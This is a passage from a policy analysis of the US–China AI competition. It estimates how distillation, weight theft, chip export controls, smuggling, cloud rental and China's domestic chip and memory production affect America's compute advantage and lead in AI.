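Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is more one-sided. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that, by Anthropic's account, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used over 24,000 accounts to make more than 16 million exchanges with Claude that Anthropic judged to be distillation attempts. The American companies say this broke their terms of service. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) replies, correctly, that the whole industry accepts distillation as a technique, but this doesn't address the alleged breach of terms.

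How much distillation helps is uncertain. Epoch AI reads the patchy evidence as suggesting that it can cut the compute a lab needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. The formula can account for this by dividing R by that factor. If distillation effectively doubles the follower's compute, a ratio of 8 becomes an effective ratio of 4, and the lead falls from 10 months to 6.7.

| Compute ratio | Lead without copying | Odds | Lead if copying is worth a doubling | Odds |
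|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.7 months | 77% | 3.3 months | 65% |
| 8 | 10.0 months | 87% | 6.7 months | 77% |
| 16 | 13.4 months | 93% | 10.0 months | 87% |

The middle estimate of 83% for the United States falls between the two results for a ratio of 8. A policy that halved that ratio would lower the country's odds of leading by 10 to 12 percentage points, and one that doubled it would raise them by 6 to 10.

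Some estimates of distillation's effect are larger. The Institute for Progress cites an American industry estimate that stopping distillation would add about 7 months to the lead. That implies distillation reduces the compute needed by slightly more than a factor of four, which would leave a lead of only 3 months if the ratio in training compute were 8. A ratio of about 16 would fit the measured gap much better. The data can't yet distinguish a high ratio with a lot of copying from a lower ratio with little. Anthropic claims that stopping both distillation and evasion of the export controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. By the formula, 12 months needs an effective ratio of 12 and 24 months needs 144, so the upper end of that claim is very ambitious.

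A lab also needs compute to benefit from distillation, because a small model can learn only so much from a larger one. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics contest. When DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's outputs, one with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. American companies can also limit distillation by keeping their strongest models from the public. Chan argues that copying doesn't fully explain Chinese progress, since American researchers recognise real innovations in the papers Chinese labs publish. That matters for the odds because a lab can't overtake another just by imitating it.

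Theft of a model's weights, the parameter values it has learned, would be more sudden. Whoever has the weights can run the model without training it. According to the Institute for Progress, well-resourced state-backed groups can already steal them and AI companies can't prevent it. A theft could wipe out the American lead overnight, but the lead would then start to grow back, because the thief would still have only its own chips to run copies and train a successor. A theft in 2027 might therefore make little difference to who leads in 2032, while one in the final months before transformative AI could decide who leads. Theft belongs in σ in the calculation because it is a rare event with a large effect rather than a steady drain on the lead.

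### When AI does the research

The Institute for Progress reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have suggested AI research could be fully automated by 2028. The size of a company's research staff would then depend on how many copies of its best model it could run. A country with eight times as many chips as a rival could have eight times as many automated researchers.

Doubling the number of researchers doesn't double the speed of research, because they all need chips to test their ideas. AI Futures Project modelled a research workforce a thousand times larger, with each member as good as the best human, and found that progress became only 25 times faster. If we assume that speed rises as a fixed power of the number of researchers, eight times as many would make research about 2.6 times faster. That is probably too low, since the leader would also have more chips for experiments. America's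 lead in algorithms would grow each year, so the gap in effective compute would widen even if the chip ratio stayed the same.

The lead in months might still shrink, because a follower with its own automated researchers would also improve faster and reach the leader's current level sooner. If G rose from 12 to 144, so that two years of progress took one year, a ratio of 8 would give a lead of 5 months instead of 10. Those 5 months would contain as much progress as 10 do today, so the odds wouldn't necessarily fall.

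The evidence of an amplifier is mixed so far. The Institute for Progress notes that Anthropic's own tests put its Mythos models on a steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Chinese labs are also trying to use AI to speed up AI research. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, cites MiniMax's claim that its M2.7 model helped with its own training. CNAS concludes that distillation is becoming more dangerous, because a lab that copies a strong model today may get a better research assistant as well as a better product.

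### The case that compute decides, and the reply

The AI Futures Project expects China to stay 3 to 6 months behind through 2028. It estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of advanced AI chips, China 15% and everyone else 10%, and it expected those shares to hold through 2027. It also assumes, in China's favour, that Chinese firms and the government pool two-thirds of the country's compute in one project while American chips stay scattered. That project would have 10% of the world's compute and the largest American one 15 to 20%, or 1.5 to 2 times as much. With G = 12, this advantage gives a lead of 2 to 3 months, at or below the bottom of the group's range.

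The essay then responds to the objection that China has more talent. It argues that algorithms leak between companies through papers, hiring and gossip, so neither country can keep a large advantage in them for long, and that America recruits from the whole world. Because research also needs chips, the essay concludes that a Chinese advantage of two to four times in talent would make almost no difference. That conclusion is too strong, because under the same fixed-power assumption, two to four times as many researchers would make research 1.4 to 1.9 times faster, which would add up over several years if the results did not leak.

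The United States has done better on chips than the group predicted. Its share of new compute has since risen to 78%, and China's share since 2022 is closer to 10% than 15%.

The strongest reply is Chan's point that China cares more about adoption than about AGI. He accepts that the United States would have the decisive advantage if only compute and AGI mattered. But Chinese labs put more of their effort into making models cheap to run, for example by storing each of a model's numbers in four bits. The Chinese company Unitree also says it made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. China might therefore feel the effects of transformative AI first, even with slightly older models.

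That is a good argument about who benefits, and it weakens the essay's claim that America "wins", but it does much less to show that China would have the most capable system. The more serious weakness on that narrower question, which the AI Futures Project admits, is that its argument depends on AI starting to speed up its own development around 2027 or 2028. The group agrees that if this happens only in the 2030s, China will be in a strong position, with more chips of its own and the power to run them.

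## How much computing power have export controls kept from China?

Export controls account for part of the American advantage of roughly eight to one in compute. Since October 2022 the US government has barred China from buying the best American AI chips. It has changed its rules on the second-best chips several times, and in November 2026 it began to restrict renting chips abroad. Estimating how much compute the controls have kept from China requires comparing the chips Chinese companies would have bought without the controls to those they got, including any they smuggled or rented.

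### How a chip rule works

BIS defines which chips a rule covers mainly by their total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is nearly 16,000. The H200 has the same TPP because it differs only in having more and faster memory.

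A company that wants to send a chip above the threshold to a controlled country must apply for a licence. BIS announces in advance how it will treat applications. Under a presumption of denial it refuses nearly all, under a presumption of approval it grants nearly all, and under case-by-case review it weighs each one. The government can therefore open or close a market by changing how it treats applications, without changing the threshold.

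The buyer's nationality matters as well as the destination. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023), since late 2023 a controlled chip has needed a licence anywhere in the world if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Alibaba therefore can't avoid the rules by buying through a subsidiary in Singapore. The requirement applies even to chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, because TSMC makes them with American technology.

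BIS also keeps an Entity List of companies that exporters may not supply without a licence. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Commerce Department added seven Southeast Asian firms to the list on 23 November 2026, including Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and large Nvidia customer.

### The rules from 2022 to 2025

The October 2022 rule covered chips that exceeded two thresholds, one for performance and one for the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia slowed the links on its H100 and sold the result to China as the H800. A year later BIS dropped the link-speed test, so the H800 needed a licence too. It also limited performance density (performance per unit of chip area) to stop buyers from assembling the same computing power out of many smaller chips.

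The 2023 rule extended the licence requirement to more than 40 countries, including Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had seen Chinese buyers obtain restricted items through third countries, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). BIS said then that the purpose was to keep China from chips "critical for military advantage".

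In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, exempted 18 allies, and capped how many chips most other countries could receive. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), the rule made an exception for small purchases of up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer each year, or about 1,700 H100s. The caps might have made both smuggling and renting harder, since fewer countries would have had chips to spare. But according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it formally withdrew it in November 2026.

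Nvidia designed the H20 chip to stay within the 2023 limits. The H100 is 3.3 to 6.7 times as fast, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*, but the H20 has plenty of high-bandwidth memory, which helps a lot with running models. The Trump administration banned the H20 in April 2025 and lifted the ban in July.

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, objected that officials were comparing the H20 with the best American chips rather than with what China could make in quantity. By his figures, Huawei's partner SMIC would make only 200,000 Ascend 910B chips that year. He wanted a threshold that would stay just ahead of China's production as it changed. That would let American firms compete for Chinese customers without giving those customers anything they couldn't get at home, though BIS would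 need good information about Chinese factories to set the threshold.

### Opening the door to the H200

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with the US government collecting a 25% fee. He argued that the sales would reduce demand for Chinese chips and so keep American firms ahead of Chinese chipmakers, according to Reuters' *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

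This was a much bigger concession than allowing H20 sales. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues calculate in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) that the change could shrink the performance gap between Nvidia's best chips and those China may buy from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into law on 15 January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, provided that the exporter meets several conditions:

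- Shipments of a chip model to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- The sale may not delay any American order or take factory capacity away from chips for American customers.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and certain other countries.

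The cap allows large exports. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* cites a CNAS estimate that Nvidia may have sold about 2 million H200s in the United States, so China could receive about a million. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* supports using a ratio but would base it on each country's relative compute. That would make more sense, because a cap on one chip model doesn't account for how many newer chips American companies have or how many chips China gets from other sources.

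Under the rule, a Chinese company that wants H200s for a data centre outside China still faces a presumption of denial, even though it might get a licence for one in Shanghai.

Critics thought that allowing H200 sales to China gave up the one policy that worked. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China* argues that chip controls are the only American measure able to slow China's AI progress, because chips are the most important input and China's own production is severely limited. The Carnegie Endowment made the more useful point that the number of chips sold matters more than which model is sold. A few hundred thousand H200s would have a modest effect, and several million would have a very large one. It cited an Institute for Progress estimate that China would probably buy more than 2 million chips over the following year if sales were unrestricted.

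### How many chips did China ask for, and how many arrived?

The best data come from licensing records that Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published on 19 November 2026. Companies asked for permission to send 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000 of them (Reuters, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, 2026). They were Nvidia H200s and AMD's equivalent, the MI325X. Tencent's share was 150,000, Alibaba's 75,000 and Baidu's 43,000. All three companies are on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged military backing.

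Hardly any of these chips seem to have reached China. Nvidia had planned to send a first batch of 40,000 to 80,000 by mid-February, but Lau and colleagues report that none of the approved chips had shipped by May. In July, Kessler told Congress that shipments had begun but that "very few" chips had been sent, according to Shepardson and Freifeld. By November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China. AMD has not published a figure.

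Reuters' *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for U.S. goods* reported in 2021 that, according to the Commerce Department, companies use only about half of the export licences they receive. But a usage rate close to zero is unusual, and it isn't clear who was responsible for it. Nvidia points to the strict conditions and limited volumes in its licences. China also had doubts. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a Chinese debate in which some wanted to buy the best available chips to avoid falling further behind and others gave priority to self-reliance.

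The reason those 879,000 chips stayed out of China matters for the default odds. The controls kept them out if American conditions put buyers off, but if Beijing or Nvidia stopped the sales, they could resume under the same American rules.

The 3.4 million figure is also a poor measure of what China would have bought, because companies that expect a partial refusal have a reason to ask for more than they need. Forkast, citing data reported by Reuters, says Chinese companies ordered more than 2 million H200s after the January rule, at about $27,000 each, when Nvidia had only about 700,000 in stock. At that price, 3.4 million would cost $92 billion, nearly as much as the big Chinese cloud companies' projected investment for 2026, and buyers would also have had to pay for buildings, power and networks.

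About 2 million chips a year is therefore a reasonable estimate of demand, and it matches the Institute for Progress figure. An H200 counts as roughly one H100-equivalent, so a year of open sales would have given China about 2 million H100-equivalents, compared with its entire stock of 2 to 2.8 million. The US government had approved 879,000 chips, so US refusals account for roughly 1.1 million of the chips China went without.

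Nvidia still sells chips to China. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the company sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips to the region in the three months to October. Few of these can have been for data centres, since Nvidia's revenue from Chinese data centres was near zero in August, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

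### Smuggled chips

Smuggled chips typically leave the United States or Taiwan as legal exports to a company in a third country, which then sends them on to China. Epoch AI estimates the total smuggled at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The range is wide because nobody keeps records of successful smuggling.

Prosecutions give a lower limit on smuggling. In December 2025 the Justice Department said it had broken up a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). Anthropic cites a much larger case, in which prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers. At $27,000 a chip, the two cases would involve at most 6,000 and 93,000 chips respectively, and probably fewer, because server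 prices include other parts.

Other evidence suggests that smuggling goes well beyond these cases. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath on 1 December 2026 that some of the company's chips had ended up in China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports a social media post in which Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group all developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. These chips are a generation newer than the H200, and no American company may sell them to China. Even if DePue is right, the labs might have rented some of the chips abroad instead of smuggling them.

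BIS has few resources to stop any of this. In January 2026, Congress was preparing to give it $235 million, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). That is less than a tenth of the value of the servers in the Supermicro case, and the money also has to pay for every other kind of export control.

The handling of Megaspeed does not inspire confidence either. According to a New York Times account summarised by Lau and colleagues, Commerce agents investigated the company for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure.

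### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

Until late 2026, a Chinese company could legally use chips through the cloud that it was not allowed to buy. BIS treated computing power as a service and advised publicly that a cloud provider is not exporting, because it ships nothing to the customer. A lab in Beijing could send its data to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there and download the result.

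*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are commercially available to rent, more than three times China's own stock. The Institute for Progress, in figures that Singh reports, thinks remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. A quarter of ChinaTalk's total of about 2.7 million would be nearly 700,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic, citing the *Financial Times*, says Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on remote compute in Southeast Asia.

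On 16 November 2026 BIS issued a rule to restrict remote access to advanced chips, effective three days later. It requires anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre to get a licence if they know the centre provides more than 12 million TPP of remote computing to companies from China or another embargoed country. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the control can also cover chips already in place. If a foreign data centre starts renting them to a Chinese company above the limit, its operator needs American permission. Operators who already have such customers get 90 days to obtain a licence.

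The limit of 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This is far too low for a frontier training run, since the largest models now need tens or hundreds of thousands of chips to train. To rent 700,000 chips in lots of 750, Chinese companies would need over 900 separate data centres. They can't avoid the limit by dividing one large cluster on paper, because it applies to the combined total of all sites networked into a single pool.

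Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that someone will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they report what they do. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the United Arab Emirates as a sixth destination, with an exception for preapproved buyers.

The rule has several weak points:

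- It exempts computing used only for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that an app shows its users. Chinese internet companies run many of these, and an operator may find it hard to tell what a customer's chips are doing.
- It attaches to exports and to later transfers abroad, so it may not stop a Chinese lab from renting chips inside the United States. The Carnegie Endowment had warned in May that a rule aimed only at foreign data centres would push Chinese firms in that direction.
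- A court might strike part of it down. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had previously urged Congress to pass a law giving it this power, apparently because it thought it needed one. The House passed that law, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had not voted on it when Anthropic wrote in May.

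By early December Congress was close to tightening the rules again. Eastland reports that leaders of both chambers had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access by law. The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips sent abroad to have a way to show their location. The Match Act concerns chipmaking machines. None was law yet, so the default odds should exclude them unless the defence bill passes before the end of the month.

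### What would sales do to the compute ratio?

The Institute for Progress has published the most detailed scenarios, which cover only chips made in 2026. They therefore show how fast the gap would grow or shrink, not its total size. With no exports to China and no smuggling, the institute estimates that the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much new compute as China. The higher figure assumes that developers use the four-bit number format in which Blackwell chips are fastest. Unrestricted H200 sales would cut the advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending on how many chips China wanted and how widely developers adopted that format.

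The Institute for Progress separately estimates that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China if no chips were sold or smuggled there. Sales of the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip that Nvidia designed for China, would reduce that advantage to less than fourfold. If every American chip company sold comparable chips in the largest quantities the institute considers, China would come out slightly ahead, by 1.1 to 1. Although each B30A is weaker than Nvidia's best chips, a training cluster of B30As would cost only about 20% more than an equally powerful one built from those chips, and Chinese subsidies could cover the difference.

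To see what these scenarios mean for the total, suppose the United States has R times China's compute today, its stock grows by a factor g in a year, and it adds r times as much new compute as China does. After a year the ratio is

new ratio = gR / (1 + (g − 1)R / r).

The table uses R = 8 and g = 3.3, the growth of the world's stock. It ignores chips that wear out.

| Scenario | US advantage in new chips | US advantage in total after a year |
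|---|---|---|
| No exports, no smuggling | 21 to 49 | 14 to 19 |
| Unrestricted H200 sales | 1.2 to 6.7 | 1.6 to 7 |
| B30A sales | Less than 4 | Less than 5 |
| All comparable American chips, most aggressive case | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The lowest figures are unrealistic for a single year. To lower the ratio to 1.6, China would have to add more than 30 million H100-equivalents, which would cost more than $800 billion at H200 prices. The 2 million H200s that China seems to have wanted in 2026 would have lowered the ratio from 8 to about 6.

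The H20 would matter much less. A million of them would add only 150,000 to 300,000 H100-equivalents and lower today's ratio from 8 to between 7 and 7.6. These figures understate the H20's value for running models.

Anthropic cites two other estimates. In one, Huawei produces 4% as much total processing performance as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. That would give Nvidia alone an advantage of 25 to 1, rising to 50 to 1, which is close to the Institute for Progress range for a complete ban. In the other, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened China's access to American chips. Whether Huawei can do better is a separate question, as is whether the controls help it by protecting its home market.

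### The case for tighter rules

Anthropic argues its case with two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the US government has closed the loopholes for smuggled and rented chips, tightened controls on chipmaking machines and curbed distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. When an American lab makes another advance as large as Mythos Preview, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030, which leaves time to fix weaknesses in software and agree on rules for the technology.

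In the second version, the US government has left the loopholes open or loosened the controls. Chinese labs are only a few months behind, and Beijing compensates by putting AI to use faster. It also sells cheap data centres abroad. China can export Huawei's chips because licensed, smuggled and rented American chips meet its needs at home.

Anthropic gives no probability for either version. It has a commercial interest in the first, because tighter rules would hold back Chinese competitors and leave more chips for American companies like Anthropic to rent. Its numbers also don't fit together well, because the 11-fold compute advantage it cites is slightly less than a 12-month lead requires, even without any copying.

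Its best evidence comes from executives at leading Chinese labs, who have the opposite interest. They name the shortage of compute as a main limit on their progress and blame the export controls for it. One of them, at a large Chinese cloud company, called the effect of supplying American chips "huge, really huge".

A sceptic can use Anthropic's other evidence to argue against its position. If DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned chips, and Alibaba and ByteDance train theirs in Southeast Asia, the controls have not stopped any of them from building a model close to the frontier. At the top of Epoch AI's range, smuggled chips would make up more than half of China's total stock. A training run uses only a small part of a country's stock, so even 100,000 chips that get past the controls may be enough to train the next Chinese frontier model.

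This is a good reason to doubt that controls can keep a particular lab from training a particular model, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they limit China's total computing power. China seems to have wanted more H200s in one year than all the chips it has ever smuggled, even by the highest estimate. Smuggled chips are also expensive and hard to get repaired, and a rule change can cut off access to rented ones, as the November rule may do. If compute matters mainly because it lets a lab run thousands of experiments and serve millions of customers, leaky controls still make a large difference.

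### How far can chip rules move the ratio?

With loose rules, the ratio would probably fall from 8 to between 4 and 6. The estimate of 6 assumes that China buys about 2 million H200s a year, and the estimate of 4 assumes that it can buy Blackwell-class chips in large numbers for about two years. Sales could begin quickly, because the licensing system for the H200 already exists and Nvidia only needs to make the chips.

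Tight rules could raise the ratio to between 11 and 14. Ending all remote access would alone cut China's compute by a quarter and raise the ratio to almost 11. Reaching 14 would require a year with no sales or smuggling, which BIS is unlikely to achieve on its budget. Any higher figure also depends on how many developers adopt four-bit numbers, which export rules can't control.

With effective compute growing 12-fold a year, loose rules would shorten the American lead by 1.4 to 3.3 months, and tight rules would lengthen it by 1.5 to 2.7 months. But the November rule is already in force, so the move from 8 to 11 is part of the default odds to the extent that BIS enforces the rule. A new law that only repeated the restriction on renting would add little beyond preventing a future president from removing it without Congress.

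## Can China make its own AI chips, and do the controls speed that up?

China also makes its own AI chips. Its government pays for fabs and pushes companies to buy domestic chips, while the United States and its allies restrict its access to the machines and memory those fabs need. Critics think these controls help the Chinese policy succeed.

### Subsidies and controls

In 2014 China's central government set up a state investment fund for semiconductors, known as the Big Fund. It raised about 139 billion yuan in its first round, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion (about $48 billion) in 2024. Local governments also invest. The city of Hefei, for example, helped found CXMT, China's largest maker of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers.

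The government also influences what companies buy. According to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*, officials began to push Chinese companies towards domestic chips after Washington banned the H20 in 2025. Companies were already switching by the time Washington allowed sales of the H200. Eric Xu, who heads Huawei, admits that Chinese chips are less powerful but points out that nobody abroad can cut off the supply.

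The Dutch government has kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines out of China since 2019 and restricted ASML's best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines in 2023. The US government limited sales of American chipmaking equipment to China in 2022 and added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to its export controls in December 2024.

Chinese firms stockpiled ahead of these rules. Epoch AI estimates that they bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM just before the memory ban. China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. The Decoder reports that Huawei also got around the rules to obtain more than 2.9 million AI dies (the silicon pieces that do the computing) from TSMC. Much of China's recent output came from these stocks, which it can use only once.

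### Advanced chips without EUV

DUV machines print with light at a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and EUV machines use 13.5 nanometres. The best DUV machines put a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which focuses the light more sharply.

SMIC has to rely on DUV, exposing each layer several times, and that method is close to its limit. SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than a 5-nanometre-class process this decade, while TSMC moves on to 1.6 and then 1.4 nanometres. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, does about a seventh as many operations per second as Nvidia's B300, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei's chips will remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

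To compensate, Huawei links far more chips together, up to 8,192 in a system due at the end of 2026, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. But data moving between distant chips has to pass through shared links, so the system works well only if the software keeps most of the traffic local. Huawei also plans to stack two layers of logic in its AI chips, a technique it calls LogicFolding and already uses in phone chips. The first AI chip made this way is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia is expected to stack denser layers.

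China began producing its own immersion DUV lithography machines in 2026, according to *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026). *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) put the rate at five machines a year, compared with 130 at ASML, and reported that China's EUV prototype had not made any chips.

In October the start-up Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source with a claimed output of 15 watts. ASML introduced 250-watt sources for commercial production in 2018 and 2019. The 15-watt figure may also be too high. The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's* reports a suspicion that the company measured the light where it is produced, while ASML measures it further along. Li's *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* puts mass production three to five years away. A complete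 machine also needs extremely precise mirrors and a stage that moves the wafer, and ASML relies on more than 800 suppliers for its parts. Richard Yu, a Huawei executive, has confirmed that China is developing such a machine but gave no date, according to the Russian report *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). Chinese EUV machines are therefore unlikely to add much to AI chip output before 2032.

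### Yield

Yield is the share of dies on a wafer that work. Industry insiders cited by Hindustan Times put it at about 40% for advanced chips made with older machines, compared with the usual 80%. Large dies suffer most, because each is more likely to contain a defect. If defects are spread evenly,

yield = e^(−D × A),

where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI gives the example of a phone chip of 137 square millimetres with a yield of 70%. At the same defect rate, a die of 800 square millimetres would have a yield of only 12%. Huawei's Ascend 950 uses two dies of about 400 square millimetres, for which the formula gives 35%, close to the insiders' figure.

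Production is also slow. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC and its partners need about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend processor. TSMC needs about three months for similar chips.

Even so, SMIC could make far more AI dies than China can use. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, conservatively estimated SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. A wafer has room for about 140 Ascend 950 dies. If 20,000 wafers a month went to the Ascend 950, with a yield of 40%, a further 20% loss in packaging and half an H100's computing power per chip, output would be about 2.7 million H100-equivalents a year, three times what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

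### High-bandwidth memory

Huawei can't produce that much because it lacks enough memory. Chinese firms have only begun to stack DRAM into HBM. Epoch AI estimates that CXMT and a smaller firm, XMC, will supply Huawei with enough HBM for about 240,000 chips in 2026. Those chips would provide as much computing power as roughly 120,000 H100s, less than a twentieth of what SMIC's dies would allow in the example above.

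Huawei gets the rest of its output from other sources. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026:

- 750,000 use a slower kind of memory that Chinese firms can make in quantity. These chips suit the first stage of running a model, when it reads the user's text, but are worse at writing the answer.
- 430,000 use foreign HBM from the stockpile or from smugglers, which went into an older model of chip.
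- 240,000 use Chinese HBM.
- 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM.

Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative, and they rest partly on unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors. It is also unclear where Huawei gets its HBM. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) found that Huawei was selling HBM under its own name without saying who made it, while no Chinese manufacturer was yet producing any in volume.

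CXMT is expanding quickly and has the money to continue. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.8 billion, about seven times that of a year earlier, according to the state newspaper Global Times (*Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*). Most of that came from ordinary DRAM during a worldwide shortage. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase the wafers it uses for HBM from 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028.

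More Chinese memory will help Huawei less than one might expect, because Huawei will also fall further behind Nvidia in the computing power it gets from each gigabyte. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's lead over what Huawei can produce with Chinese memory by multiplying its lead in usable HBM by its lead in computing power per gigabyte. For 2026 it puts these leads at 73 times and 2.7 times, so Nvidia produces nearly 200 times as much computing power. For 2028 it puts them at 11 times and 9 times, so Nvidia still produces about 100 times as much. The memory ban is therefore the most important control now, but by 2028 the lack of EUV machines, which holds down Huawei's computing power per gigabyte, will matter about as much.

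### Software

Nvidia's chips run on CUDA, software that developers have been improving for almost twenty years. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but returned to Nvidia after Huawei's own engineers could not complete a training run. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, cites a finding by DeepSeek's researchers that Huawei's 910C performs 60% as well as Nvidia's H100, although the two chips' specifications are closer than that.

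Software is the bottleneck that China can overcome most easily, because export controls can't stop Chinese developers from gaining experience with domestic chips. Chinese labs that have to use Ascend chips find faults and report them to Huawei, which can then fix the software and improve its next chip. DeepSeek has already released tools that make Ascend chips easier for other developers to use.

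### How much does China make?

Epoch AI and McGuire both estimate that Huawei produces only a few per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia. McGuire wrote in December 2025 and deliberately made generous assumptions, so his agreement with Epoch AI's later, more detailed model makes the estimate more credible.

| Estimate | Year | Huawei's output, H100-equivalents | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
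| Epoch AI, all sources of memory | 2026 | 880,000 | Under 4% |
| McGuire, high end of public estimates | 2027 | About 1 million | 1% |
| McGuire, twice that number of chips | 2027 | About 2 million | 2% |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | 2028 | About 1 million | 1% |
| Epoch AI, with ten times as much smuggled HBM | 2028 | 11 million | 11% |
| Epoch AI, optimistic growth in Chinese memory | 2030 | 12 to 18 million | 12 to 18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

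Epoch AI considers the smuggling case implausible because it would need over $40 billion of memory in a year. Huawei has since brought its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, forward by three quarters to early 2027, as Ma (2026) reports in *China's chip push gains momentum*. The earlier release won't raise total output much while memory is scarce.

Other Chinese firms add to these figures. Cambricon, the best known, planned to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, though Tom's Hardware notes that it competes with Huawei for SMIC's wafers. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for 80% of the AI computing power China produces, which would put the national total for 2026 at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

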